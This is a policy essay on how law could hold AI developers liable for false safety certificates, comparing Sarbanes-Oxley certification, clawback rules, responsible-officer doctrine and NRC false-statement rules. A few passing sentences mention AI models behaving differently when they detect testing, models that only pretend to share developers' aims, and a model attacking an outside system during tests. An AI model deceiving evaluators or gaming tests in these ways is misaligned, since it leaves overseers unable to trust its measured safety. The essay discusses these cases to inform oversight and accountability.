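Procedural claims are especially open to misleading omission. Suppose the developer ran six tests for a network route. Five found none, and the sixth opened a connection to an outside server. A certificate that lists only the five tests that found no route, and gives their results accurately, is true but misleading. Without a rule against misleading omissions, the developer would not be liable for it, even under strict liability.

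A rule against all omissions would be unworkable, however, because no certificate can include everything. The rule has to be limited to material facts. Under securities law, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, whatever the company thought of it. A law on safety certificates could use the same standard, with a reasonable regulator or customer in place of the investor. The sixth test clearly would matter to either. A seventh test that crashed before producing a result probably would not, unless it kept crashing and nobody had explained why.

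A small error can be material if it is near a threshold. If a regulator allows release only when a model refuses at least 95% of a set of harmful requests, certifying 95.2% when the true figure is 94.8% changes the decision, while certifying 99.2% instead of 98.8% does not. A fact can also be material without being statistically significant. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that a drug company's silence about reports of adverse reactions could amount to securities fraud even though there were too few reports to be statistically significant. A developer that saw its model attack an outside system twice in a thousand test runs could not safely omit the attacks just because there were only two.

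A materiality requirement also protects signers from penalties for trivial mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented example of a well-documented safety claim, in which a training method "reduces refusal-rate" on a set of dangerous requests from 71% to 94%. The sentence is literally false because the rate rose. The figures make the meaning clear, and the slip would hardly change anyone's decision, but a strict regime without a materiality requirement could fine the developer for it.

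### Forecasts

A forecast such as "Nobody will get useful help with a biological weapon from this model in the next year" is neither true nor false when somebody signs it. If the law penalises the signer whenever such a forecast fails, it makes the signer an insurer against the event and in effect imposes liability for harm. If liability instead depends on whether the signer believed the forecast and had the basis that a reader would expect, the law treats the forecast as an opinion, as in *Omnicare*. Some securities laws go further and protect certain forecasts altogether.

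Forecasts are easy to miss because developers often write them in the present tense. "The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure" is mostly a prediction about what other people will do with it. NTIA warns in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* that developers may make inaccurate claims because they lack information about how customers deploy their systems. A strict penalty cannot give developers that information. A developer could replace part of the forecast with a fact about the past, such as the number of serious incidents in 90 days of use, or with a promise to suspend any customer who attempts an attack. Breaking the promise would be a failure to act, which a regulator can penalise without deciding whether a prediction was reasonable.

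### What AI developers claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. Under their rule, a score counts as normative once an author uses it to argue that a model should be released, that a safeguard is adequate, or that a model has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold. They set out five main types of safety claim. The table gives an example of each from their paper and adds what a regulator would have to show under a strict rule. In the fourth row, "uplift" means added ability to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

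| Type | Example | Kind of claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public test | Fact | The same prompts and grading rules give a materially different figure |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Fact | A comparison with the untrained model gives a different reduction |
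| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of variants of known attacks | Fact if the list of variants is fixed, otherwise judgement | A different result on the fixed list |
| Red-team summary | An outside team found no CBRN uplift above the threshold | Procedure and judgement | The team did find it, or never looked |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Judgement and forecast | Proof that the signer did not believe it, or lacked the basis it implied |

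The paper argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. A strict penalty would therefore apply most reliably to the benchmark scores in the top rows and hardly at all to the summary that persuades a government to allow release. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have authors narrow any claim whose evidence no outsider can examine, even in confidence. Such a claim could appear as background but could not support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold. A regulator could apply the same condition to certificates by refusing to rely on any claim whose evidence its inspectors may not see.

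### Signing a safety case

Developers increasingly present their judgements as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the versions AI researchers have produced and give a sample of their own. Its top-level claim is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The next level contains claims about controlling particular hazards, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the bottom level contains references to test results and other data.

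Someone who signed the whole structure would be guaranteeing the future at the top level, which no careful person could do under a strict penalty. At the bottom level, they would be vouching for facts that the developer can check. The steps in between are inferences, which can be weak even if they contain no false sentences. *Omnicare* suggests a workable division, with strict liability for the evidence and a test of sincerity and fair disclosure for the conclusion.

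Feakins and colleagues identify a gap that would defeat this division. One published framework cites evidence for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining why that evidence is enough. Every test result could be accurate and the claim still wrong. The only false statement a regulator could point to would be "no risk", which a single discovered risk would disprove. Safety engineers in other industries instead document the remaining risk and name somebody who accepts it. A sentence such as "we accept the remaining risk described in section 4" records a decision, so only the description in section 4 can be false.

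They also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests. A certificate limited to release tests would not cover those earlier decisions. But a safety case that developers keep revising is awkward to sign, since the signature covers only the version that was signed. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what an organisation has already decided. A penalty that applies only to the evidence might encourage paper safety, because it gives the developer no reason to improve the argument.

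### Making "our safeguards are robust" falsifiable

A court would probably treat "our safeguards are robust" as promotional language, too vague to be true or false. Developers already vary in how much they commit to. NTIA compares two descriptions of training data that Meta published in 2023. For its first LLaMA model, Meta gave a breakdown by source, with 67% from a single collection of web pages. For LLaMA 2, it described only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". An auditor with access to the data could disprove the first description if it were false, but would struggle to disprove the second. NTIA adds that when disclosures differ this much, readers can't tell whether a firm is hiding something or doesn't know.

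A version of the safeguards claim that a regulator could prove false might read as follows, with invented figures:

"On 1 September we put the 2,400 harmful requests in Annex A to the released version of the model, once each, with all safeguards on. It gave harmful help in 24 cases under the grading rules in Annex B. Annex C describes every successful attack on these safeguards recorded in our incident log up to that date."

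An inspector can rerun the requests, regrade the answers and compare Annex C with the log. The statement's final sentence refers to the log because nobody could honestly promise a complete list of attacks. However, this gives the developer a reason to log fewer attacks.

The new version also leaves out most of what "robust" was meant to convey. A reader of the original would expect the safeguards to hold against people who adapt their methods, but the new version covers only 2,400 fixed requests. An engineer who thinks a determined attacker would get through within a week could honestly sign it. The developer could also train the model to refuse the requests in Annex A and little else. The results may not carry over to ordinary use either, because models now distinguish tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note, citing the 2026 International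 AI Safety Report.

Keeping the annexes confidential would make it harder for attackers to learn from them, but customers would have to trust whoever had read them. The developer could restore some of the lost meaning by signing a judgement: "On this evidence, we believe that a skilled attacker would need more than a week to defeat the safeguards. Two of the nine engineers we consulted disagreed." A regulator could penalise the developer for misstating the number of engineers without proving intent. To penalise the stated belief, it would need evidence that the signers did not hold it, or that they had left out something a reader would expect it to be based on.

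## Who signs, and what signing changes inside the firm

When a company pays a fine for a false safety claim, the people who run it bear little of the cost. A chief executive who owns 0.1% of the shares bears about $200,000 of a $200 million penalty. If the law fines her instead, she bears the whole amount, but she cannot pay $200 million, and any fine she can pay will be small compared with what the company gains from the claim.

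The company can also offset a personal fine by promising to reimburse the signer, buying her insurance, or raising her salary to cover the risk. If the law lets the company choose who signs, it can pick somebody with few assets and no say over the release. A legislature that wants a personal sanction to work therefore has to name the office that signs and forbid reimbursement. One person then has a reason to ask awkward questions before signing and the authority to insist on answers. A corporate fine can be large enough to outweigh the gain from a false claim, but it leaves the company to decide who should ask those questions.

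### The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

The best-known law that specifies who must sign is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Some writers want to copy it for AI developers. New York's financial regulator already requires company officers to sign cybersecurity filings.

Section 302 of the Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2010), requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and, "based on the officer's knowledge", both that it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition.

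The next statements carry no such qualifier. The officers certify that they have designed internal controls to bring material information to their attention, that they have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, and that the report gives their conclusions. They also certify that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. An officer can still plead ignorance about the accounts, but she has vouched for the system that was supposed to inform her. A safety certificate could work the same way. The head of security might certify only that she knows of no open route, if she also certifies that engineers must report every firewall change and that she checked last month whether they do.

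Courts have not settled how much fault a false section 302 certificate requires. The leading case concerns Basin Water, a maker of water-treatment units that restated its accounts for 2006 and 2007. The SEC accused its former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and former finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, of inflating revenue, and a trial judge cleared them. In *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen*, Judge Clifton (2016) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that officers break the SEC's certification rule if they sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". The majority expressly declined to say what state of mind the rule requires, though its wording sounds like negligence. Judge Bea, concurring, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. The court sent the case back for a jury trial without deciding whether either man had done anything wrong.

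Section 906 adds a criminal offence. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) requires the same two officers to certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances. The certificate is not limited to what the officer knows, but she commits the offence only if she certifies a report knowing that it falls short. She then faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if she does so "willfully". The section does not explain how somebody could knowingly sign a false certificate without doing so wilfully. In federal criminal law "willfully" usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, which would reserve the higher penalties for officers who also knew they were committing an offence.

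It is hard to prove that a chief executive knew about a fraud, even an enormous one. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with false certification among many other offences. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

### What investors made of the oaths

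The SEC created a natural experiment just before the Act. On 27 June 2002 it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports or explain under oath why they could not. Most had until 14 August. If investors learn something new from an oath, a company's share price should rise when its officers swear. Economists test this with an event study, which takes the share's return that day and subtracts the return predicted from the wider market's movement.

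Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied the 42 banking groups under the order. Their shares rose significantly more than expected when the officers certified, with the largest rises at banks whose assets outsiders find hard to value. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied large companies more generally and concluded that certification did not move share prices.

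The two results could both be right, since bank loans are unusually opaque and an oath may be worth more where investors can see less. But 42 companies in one industry is a small sample. Many of them swore within days of each other, so other news about banks could easily look like an effect of the oath. Neither study can show whether officers checked anything before they swore, because share prices reflect only what investors believed. The oath also covered only what the officers knew, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of a certificate that carries penalties for honest mistakes.

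### Signatures from below

A chief executive cannot personally check the accounts of a large company, or the network of a large AI developer. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for certifying officers, says they should be able to give a basis for believing each statement in the report. Many companies get that basis through sub-certification, in which division heads and accountants sign internal statements about their own parts of the business before the top officers sign. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this. However, GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a summary by Congress's audit office, explains that the SEC's rule under section 302 requires companies to maintain and regularly evaluate procedures for collecting the information in their reports. Sub-certification is an obvious way to do this.

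At the developer, the network engineer might sign a statement that he listed every open connection on 1 September. The head of testing would sign that all tests took place in that environment, the head of security would sign for both, and the chief executive would sign the certificate that goes to the regulator. The company learns from these signatures if each person signs for something they saw or did, and if the form has a space for exceptions that somebody reads. An engineer who has to write "I did not review the rule added on 30 August" gives the company information that it needs and would probably not get from a ticked box saying that "the environment was isolated".

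Long chains of signers lose information. If five people sign in turn and each passes on a doubt four times in five, a doubt that starts at the bottom reaches the chief executive only about one time in three. Asking more people to sign in parallel does not help much if they all rely on the same dashboard. A short chain with a direct line from the engineer to the final signer should work better than many signatures.

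Whether a company wants accurate sub-certificates depends partly on how much fault the law requires to penalise the chief executive. Under a knowledge standard, clean sub-certificates help her show that she believed what she signed, so she gains from collecting them even if nobody checked anything. She may even prefer forms with no space for exceptions, since a written doubt is evidence against her. Under strict liability, sub-certificates are no defence, so they are worth collecting only if they catch errors. This is one of the better arguments for strict liability. It weakens if the company can pass its loss on to the subordinate, by docking his pay or dismissing him, because sub-certification then moves the blame to the person least able to refuse to sign.

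How the company treats employees who honestly report exceptions matters at least as much. If an engineer loses his bonus because reporting an unreviewed rule delayed a release, the next engineer will sign without looking. The company could instead reward people for reporting what they know and discipline them for leaving it out. It would then judge its employees by what they knew, even where the law holds the company itself strictly liable.

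### Whether signing makes people more honest

Signing a certificate might also appeal to the signer's conscience. For several years the best-known evidence was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), which reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a form before filling it in. In its most striking result, a car insurer's customers who signed a mileage declaration at the top reported about 2,400 more miles per car, or roughly 10% more, than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage can mean a higher premium, so the higher figures seemed more honest.

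In 2020 the original team and two other researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect. They found no effect in five experiments based on the same idea, with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments, with 1,235. The following year the research blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. For example, the reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that, unlike real drivers' mileages. The journal retracted the paper.

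The failed replications compare signing early with signing late, so they leave open whether signing has an effect compared with not signing. A much larger experiment suggests that a written promise can have one. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a game and declared it for tax. The researchers assigned each person one of 21 honesty oaths or no oath. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Experts consulted by the team could not reliably predict which wording would work best.

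This is good evidence that some oaths reduce some lies, at least among online participants playing for small sums just after taking the oath. An executive signing her thirtieth quarterly certificate may not respond the same way. More importantly, the players knew what they had earned. The signers in the isolation example believe what they are signing, so being more honest will not help them discover the open route. A signature would reduce honest errors only if it made people check more, which neither line of experiments measured. A regulator could test wordings cheaply by planting faults in the papers that signers receive and counting how many they find under each version of the form.

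### Giving back the pay

A third provision of Sarbanes-Oxley, section 304, does not depend on what the officer signed. It applies when a company has to restate its accounts because of material noncompliance "as a result of misconduct". The chief executive and finance chief must then repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts, and any profit from selling its shares in that period.

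The statute does not say whose misconduct counts. The trial judge in Jensen's case thought it had to be the officers' own. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, partly because the statute uses "misconduct" to explain the company's noncompliance. It also noted that the House of Representatives had considered a version that expressly required misconduct by an officer or director, which Congress did not adopt. According to Clifton, the statute's purpose is to stop officers from profiting from misconduct at "the companies they are paid to run". The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to accept the SEC's reading, according to *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk.

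Section 304 therefore requires fault by someone, though not necessarily by the officer who pays. The majority left the meaning of "misconduct" open. Bea would have required an intentional violation of a law or standard by an employee acting for the company, so officers would owe nothing for an honest accounting error.

Congress removed that condition in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but the SEC did not carry out the instruction until 2022, when it adopted Rule 10D-1. The rule requires stock exchanges to list only companies that have a policy of recovering pay their executives received because of errors in the accounts. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) explains that Congress wanted recovery "regardless of any fault", even from officers who had no direct part in the error. Companies may not reimburse officers for the pay they return. In its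 comparison with section 304, Justia Verdict's *SEC Expands Employer Cutbacks in Compensation for Erroneous Compensation Awards* (2024) explains that the rule covers every executive officer, including heads of major divisions, and reaches back three financial years.

| Provision | Who is liable | What triggers it | Fault required | What the officer faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | A materially false or misleading certificate | Unsettled | Civil action by the SEC |
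| Section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | Certifying a report that does not comply | Knowledge, or wilfulness for the higher penalty | Up to 10 or 20 years in prison, and a fine |
| Section 304 | Chief executive and finance chief | A restatement caused by misconduct | Misconduct in the company, but not by the officer | Loss of a year's bonus and share-based pay, and of profits from share sales |
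| Rule 10D-1 | All executive officers | A restatement to correct a material error | None | Loss of the excess pay from three years |

The last column shows why Rule 10D-1 is easier to defend as fair than as a deterrent. Section 304 takes the whole year's bonus, while Rule 10D-1 takes only the excess over what the officer would have earned on correct accounts. An executive who received $1.4 million but would have received $1 million on correct accounts returns $400,000. She has little reason to complain, because she had not earned that money, but she is no worse off than if the accounts had been right from the start. If the error has only a one in four chance of coming to light, she keeps $300,000 of the excess on average.

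The SEC expects the rule to give executives more reason to prevent inadvertent errors. It may have a small effect, because executives dislike repaying money they have spent and a restatement can end a career. But the rule takes back only the gain, and only when somebody finds the error, so it cannot by itself make carelessness unprofitable. To get AI executives to check their safety claims, a legislature would need to take more than the bonus that a false claim earned.

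### Avoiding the restatement

Sanctions triggered by a correction give executives a reason to avoid making one, and in accounting they have some room to do so. A company that finds a material error in old accounts has to restate them and tell investors promptly, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. If it judges the error immaterial to those accounts, it can make a "little r" restatement by revising the figures in its next report, which attracts much less attention. The SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis on the voluntary adoption of compensation recovery provisions* (2022) counts 54 Big R and 173 little r restatements among exchange-listed companies in 2021, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions.

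Before Rule 10D-1, many companies had voluntarily adopted recovery policies, and formal restatements fell at those companies. They may have made fewer errors or admitted fewer. Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, tried to distinguish these explanations by checking revisions against the SEC's guidance and common benchmarks for materiality. She found that 29% met at least one criterion and so perhaps should have been restatements. These suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely where managers faced repayment if the company restated. The pattern was especially strong where the policy did not require misconduct, a feature that Rule 10D-1 made compulsory.

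Share prices give Thompson some support. Her *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that shares of companies with suspect revisions did worse over the following month than shares of companies with minor ones. There was no difference over three days, so investors seem to have been slow to recognize the significance of the revisions. The earlier version also reported a much larger effect of recovery policies than the published one. Companies with these policies reported 70.1% of their material misstatements as revisions, against 26.8% at other companies. The published estimate is the better one to use, but the change between versions is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

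Companies chose whether to adopt these policies, so those with and without them may differ in other ways, a problem that an experiment can remove. In *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, Pyzoha (2015) presented financial executives with a disputed error and varied how much of their pay depended on results and how expert their auditor was. Executives with more incentive pay were less willing to accept a restatement, but an auditor who specialised in the industry reduced their resistance. An AI regulator could conclude that the person whose bonus depends on a certificate should not decide whether an error in it is material.

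The SEC responded to the problem by making both kinds of restatement trigger recovery under Rule 10D-1. Thompson told her university, NDSU, that her findings had probably contributed to the change. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner who objected, said that the Commission had not substantiated its concern about opportunism and that the wider trigger could force companies to recover trivial sums. Her complaint about trivial sums is fair, but Thompson's results support the concern about opportunism more than Peirce allowed. Executives also still gain from calling an error small, because an error too small to matter to either the old or the current accounts does not trigger recovery.

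Before SEC Rule 10D-1, executives had little reason to fear that boards would take back their pay. Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020) find that companies almost never recovered pay between 2004 and 2019, despite thousands of restatements. The rule leaves boards much less choice. Zischke (2025) writes in *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1* that boards may give up if recovery would cost more than it would bring in, and treats 2025 as the first year in which they might have to enforce their new policies. It is too early to know whether executives have changed how they classify errors.

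Outsiders may soon find that harder to judge. Companies currently tick boxes on the front of their annual reports to show whether they have corrected earlier accounts and whether the correction required them to consider recovering pay. The SEC proposed removing the boxes in November 2026, though Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) notes that the duty to recover would not change. The Commission is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026).

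### Officers who answer for their position

Under US food and drug law, courts can convict an executive who signed nothing and did not know of the violation. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress had placed the risk on "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

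*United States v. Park* (1975) showed that the doctrine can apply even to the president of a large company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff, who told him that the vice-president in Baltimore was dealing with the problem, and he thought he could do nothing more useful. When the inspectors returned, they still found evidence of rodents. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. Chief Justice Burger held that prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. Park also knew of an earlier infestation in Philadelphia, which suggested that his system of delegation was not working.

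The Court allowed officers one defence, because the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible". An officer can offer evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. This is narrower than a defence of reasonable care, because it depends on what the officer had the power to do. The developer's chief executive could have ordered a second test of the network, so her defence would probably fail even if her staff had already run a good one. She would have a better case if the certificate was wrong about a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal.

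If liability follows authority rather than a signature, a company cannot avoid it by choosing a junior signer. But such liability is also easier to criticize as unfair. Justice Murphy, dissenting in Dotterweich's case, objected that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly attribute it to someone who was unaware of doing wrong. A conviction condemns a person in a way that repaying a bonus does not.

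Frankfurter replied that somebody has to bear the risk, and that a manager can at least find out about conditions in his company while the public is helpless. Burger added that executives take these positions voluntarily. These arguments are persuasive for a $250 fine and for the return of unearned pay, but much less so for prison, which the statute allows for up to a year on a first offence. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, pleaded guilty as responsible officers and each received three months in prison, though they said they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

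A federal appeals court upheld the DeCosters' sentences in 2016, but its judges disagreed about why. One of the two in the majority thought the doctrine punishes an officer's own negligence, and that the DeCosters had been negligent. Justice Stewart had read *Park* similarly when he dissented from the result in 1975. If that reading is right, the most famous example of strict criminal liability for executives is closer to a demanding duty of care, and it offers little support for imprisoning a signer who did everything a careful person would have done.

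## Two regimes that penalise honest errors: nuclear licensing and cybersecurity certification

Nuclear licensing is a firmer American example of strict liability for false statements, although the penalty usually falls on the company rather than its officers. In 1976 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, fined a power company for false statements that everyone in the case agreed the company had believed. The NRC has since softened its rule but kept it. New York's financial regulator has also penalised firms over cybersecurity certificates without finding that the signers lied. Two similar federal schemes, for software suppliers and defence contractors, require a greater degree of fault.

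### The fault under North Anna

The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build a nuclear power station at North Anna, in Louisa County, Virginia. One of its safety reports stated that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected". The site did have a fault, a fracture along which rock has moved. A campaign group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, accused VEPCO of making 24 false statements about it, and the parties later agreed to cut the list to 19. Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (2011), first published in 1975, recounts that a licensing board found 12 of them false and material.

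The board set a penalty of $60,000. In 1976 the NRC itself upheld only seven of the charges and cut the penalty to $32,500, although its staff had argued for $90,000, according to POGO, a federal government watchdog. POGO also reports that VEPCO wanted its customers to pay the fine instead of its shareholders. A utility that can add a fine to its customers' bills has little reason to check its statements more carefully, whether or not the law requires proof of fault.

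The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a licence or impose a fine for "any material false statement" in an application. In a case involving VEPCO, the NRC decided that a company could violate this rule without knowing that its statement was false. It also decided that a statement is material if a reasonable member of NRC staff should consider the information in doing their job, even if nobody relied on it. Silence on a major issue could also count as a false statement. VEPCO's alleged omissions included failing to give a licensing board evidence of suspected faulting and failing to hand over reports by its geology consultant.

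VEPCO appealed, and so did the Coalition, which thought the penalty too mild. In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the NRC's order in full. The judges thought the strict reading fitted the NRC's duty to protect public health and safety. They considered VEPCO's lack of intent to deceive only when reviewing the amount, as one reason for a small fine.

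The NRC penalised VEPCO for misinforming it, not for building on dangerous ground. In a separate proceeding, an appeal board had ruled that the site was stable and that the company could build and run the plant there without undue risk to the public. The NRC could impose the penalty even though the geological fault turned out not to matter to the plant's safety.

The NRC did not treat every mistaken statement this way. It cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's opinion, because the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. The Supreme Court drew a similar line between fact and opinion in *Omnicare* 39 years later. The NRC relied on the quality of the consultant's work, but under *Omnicare* a company can protect itself by admitting that it made no inquiry.

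VEPCO's honesty is still disputed. The parties agreed for the purposes of the case that the company had believed its statements. Yet Environmental Law Reporter describes all the charges as failures to tell the regulator's staff promptly what the company knew about the fault. BREDL, an environmental group, quotes Peter Taft, an assistant attorney general, as saying that VEPCO and its consultants "knowingly and willfully" filed false statements. The Justice Department did not prosecute, and the title of its final memorandum on the case recommended against prosecution. The Coalition asked the Fourth Circuit to consider the memorandum, but the judges refused because the NRC had not had it.

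Strict liability made the case easier to decide because the NRC could fine VEPCO without examining what its managers had believed. It also meant that the company never had to answer the accusation of concealment in the proceeding. Because the rule makes intent irrelevant, enforcing it does not produce a public finding on whether a firm lied.

### Ten years of penalties

The NRC used its new power sparingly at first. In December 1986 its chairman, Zech (1986), sent a congressman a list of all 25 enforcement actions the agency had taken over material false statements. Six were from before 1982. In March 1982 the NRC published a general enforcement policy that dealt specifically with such statements.

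The false statements varied greatly in importance. Alexandria Hospital paid $1,500 after misstating in a licence renewal application how many cases a physician had taken part in and how many physicians were authorised to use radioactive materials. The Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska paid $100,000 for a false statement about its emergency warning system. Boston Edison's penalty of $550,000 included $250,000 for a false written statement and a later failure to report that its Pilgrim plant was breaking a rule.

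Some cases involved no fine. At a meeting in November 1981, representatives of Pacific Gas & Electric told NRC staff that they had not received drafts of a consultant's report, when others at the company had. The NRC issued a notice of violation. In two other cases it withdrew the charges, in one of them because of errors in its own citations.

Only one entry describes the false statements as wilful. In that case, the manager of American Testing Laboratories had misled an inspector, and the NRC revoked the laboratory's licence. The other entries may not all be honest mistakes, because an agency that doesn't have to prove someone knew a statement was false has little reason to record whether they did. The NRC used the same accusation, "material false statement", for a clerical error in a hospital's form and for a lie to an inspector.

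### The complaint about the label

In March 1984 the NRC asked the public whether its policy had improved communication or had "a chilling effect". Twenty-nine organisations and individuals replied, including utilities, their law firms, a member of a plant's staff and an opponent of a licence. According to the Federal Register (1987), the US government's official journal, most thought the definition of "material false statement" was too broad. Many objected to the term more than to the fines. They argued that the public understood it to mean a lie, so a citation for an honest error damaged the reputations of companies and individual employees.

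Spoken statements caused particular concern. Plant staff talk to inspectors every day, often by telephone, and a company can't review each remark as it would a letter. If the two sides later disagree about what someone said, nobody can easily reconstruct it. Utilities said the risk of a citation was making people less willing to talk.

An outside advisory committee then heard 46 witnesses from the NRC's staff, the nuclear industry, law firms and consulting firms. In November 1985 it concluded that using the label for inadvertent errors would obstruct the flow of information to the NRC "if it has not already". It saw growing pressure inside companies to limit spoken communication, and reported that the label hurt staff morale and made it harder to recruit and keep capable people. Committee members conceded that the NRC had cited few omissions, but said fear of such citations was widespread.

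The committee recommended reserving the label for written statements or sworn testimony that a person knew to be wrong or made with careless disregard for the truth. The NRC could still penalise other errors under a different name. Knuth's *Recommended Changes in Enforcement Policy* had made a similar proposal, with a separate category called "truth in reporting" for errors that were not deliberate.

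This is reasonable evidence that people in the industry disliked the policy and felt exposed to it, but much weaker evidence that the NRC learned less as a result. Utilities stood to gain from a narrower rule, and the committee's main finding was partly a prediction. Nobody seems to have counted calls, voluntary reports or corrections before and after the 1976 ruling. A count would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed how much the NRC demanded of every plant.

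A few commenters took the opposite view, that the shame attached to the label gave companies a stronger reason to report accurately and on time. The NRC disagreed, again without giving figures.

### What the 1987 rule changed

In December 1987 the NRC approved a rule on the completeness and accuracy of licensees' information. The version for power reactors is 10 CFR 50.9, and the wording for other licensees is nearly identical. eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* gives the version for holders of nuclear materials, whose information must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The requirement does not mention knowledge or care, so an honest error still breaks the rule.

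The NRC changed the name of the offence and the way it graded its response. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memorandum from the NRC's secretary with the draft rule attached, records the decision to reserve the term "material false statement" for egregious cases with an element of intent. Intent could include careless disregard, which one commissioner defined as recklessness or callous indifference. The label no longer had much legal importance, because the NRC could now impose any of its sanctions for a simple inaccuracy without accusing anyone of lying.

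The new policy graded violations from severity level I, the worst, to level V, for minor ones. A violation could be rated level I, II or III in either of two ways. The table covers levels I to IV.

| Severity level | Because of how the firm behaved | Because of what the error concealed |
|---|---|---|
| I or II | The failure was wilful, or an official showed careless disregard | The information was very significant. At level II, the truth would probably have led to regulatory action, such as an order to show cause |
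| III | Officials took inadequate steps to get it right | The truth would probably have made the NRC reconsider its position or make substantial further inquiries |
| IV | No particular fault | The error was of more than minor significance |

Culpability therefore raises the severity of a violation, but a violation can be severe without it. Suppose the developer in the isolation example answered to the NRC. If the regulator would have stopped the test had it known about the open network route, the certificate could be a level II violation even though the developer had checked the network carefully. The policy is more lenient towards honest licensees than the old label was, but they can still face a serious penalty.

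The duty to volunteer information, by contrast, requires a licensee to report only what it has itself identified as having significant implications for public health and safety or for national security. FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information* gives the deadline as two working days. A company breaks this part of the rule only if it recognised the significance and failed to report. Commenters predicted that cautious firms would flood the NRC with paperwork. The NRC replied, in Chilk's draft, that a company could more easily apply a test based on its own recognition than guess what the agency would consider material.

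The answer is fair, but the test gives people a reason to stay ignorant, as any knowledge standard does. A manager who never asks whether a crack in a pipe matters has not identified it as significant. The NRC said it could look for objective signs that a company had recognised the significance, but this helps only if such signs exist.

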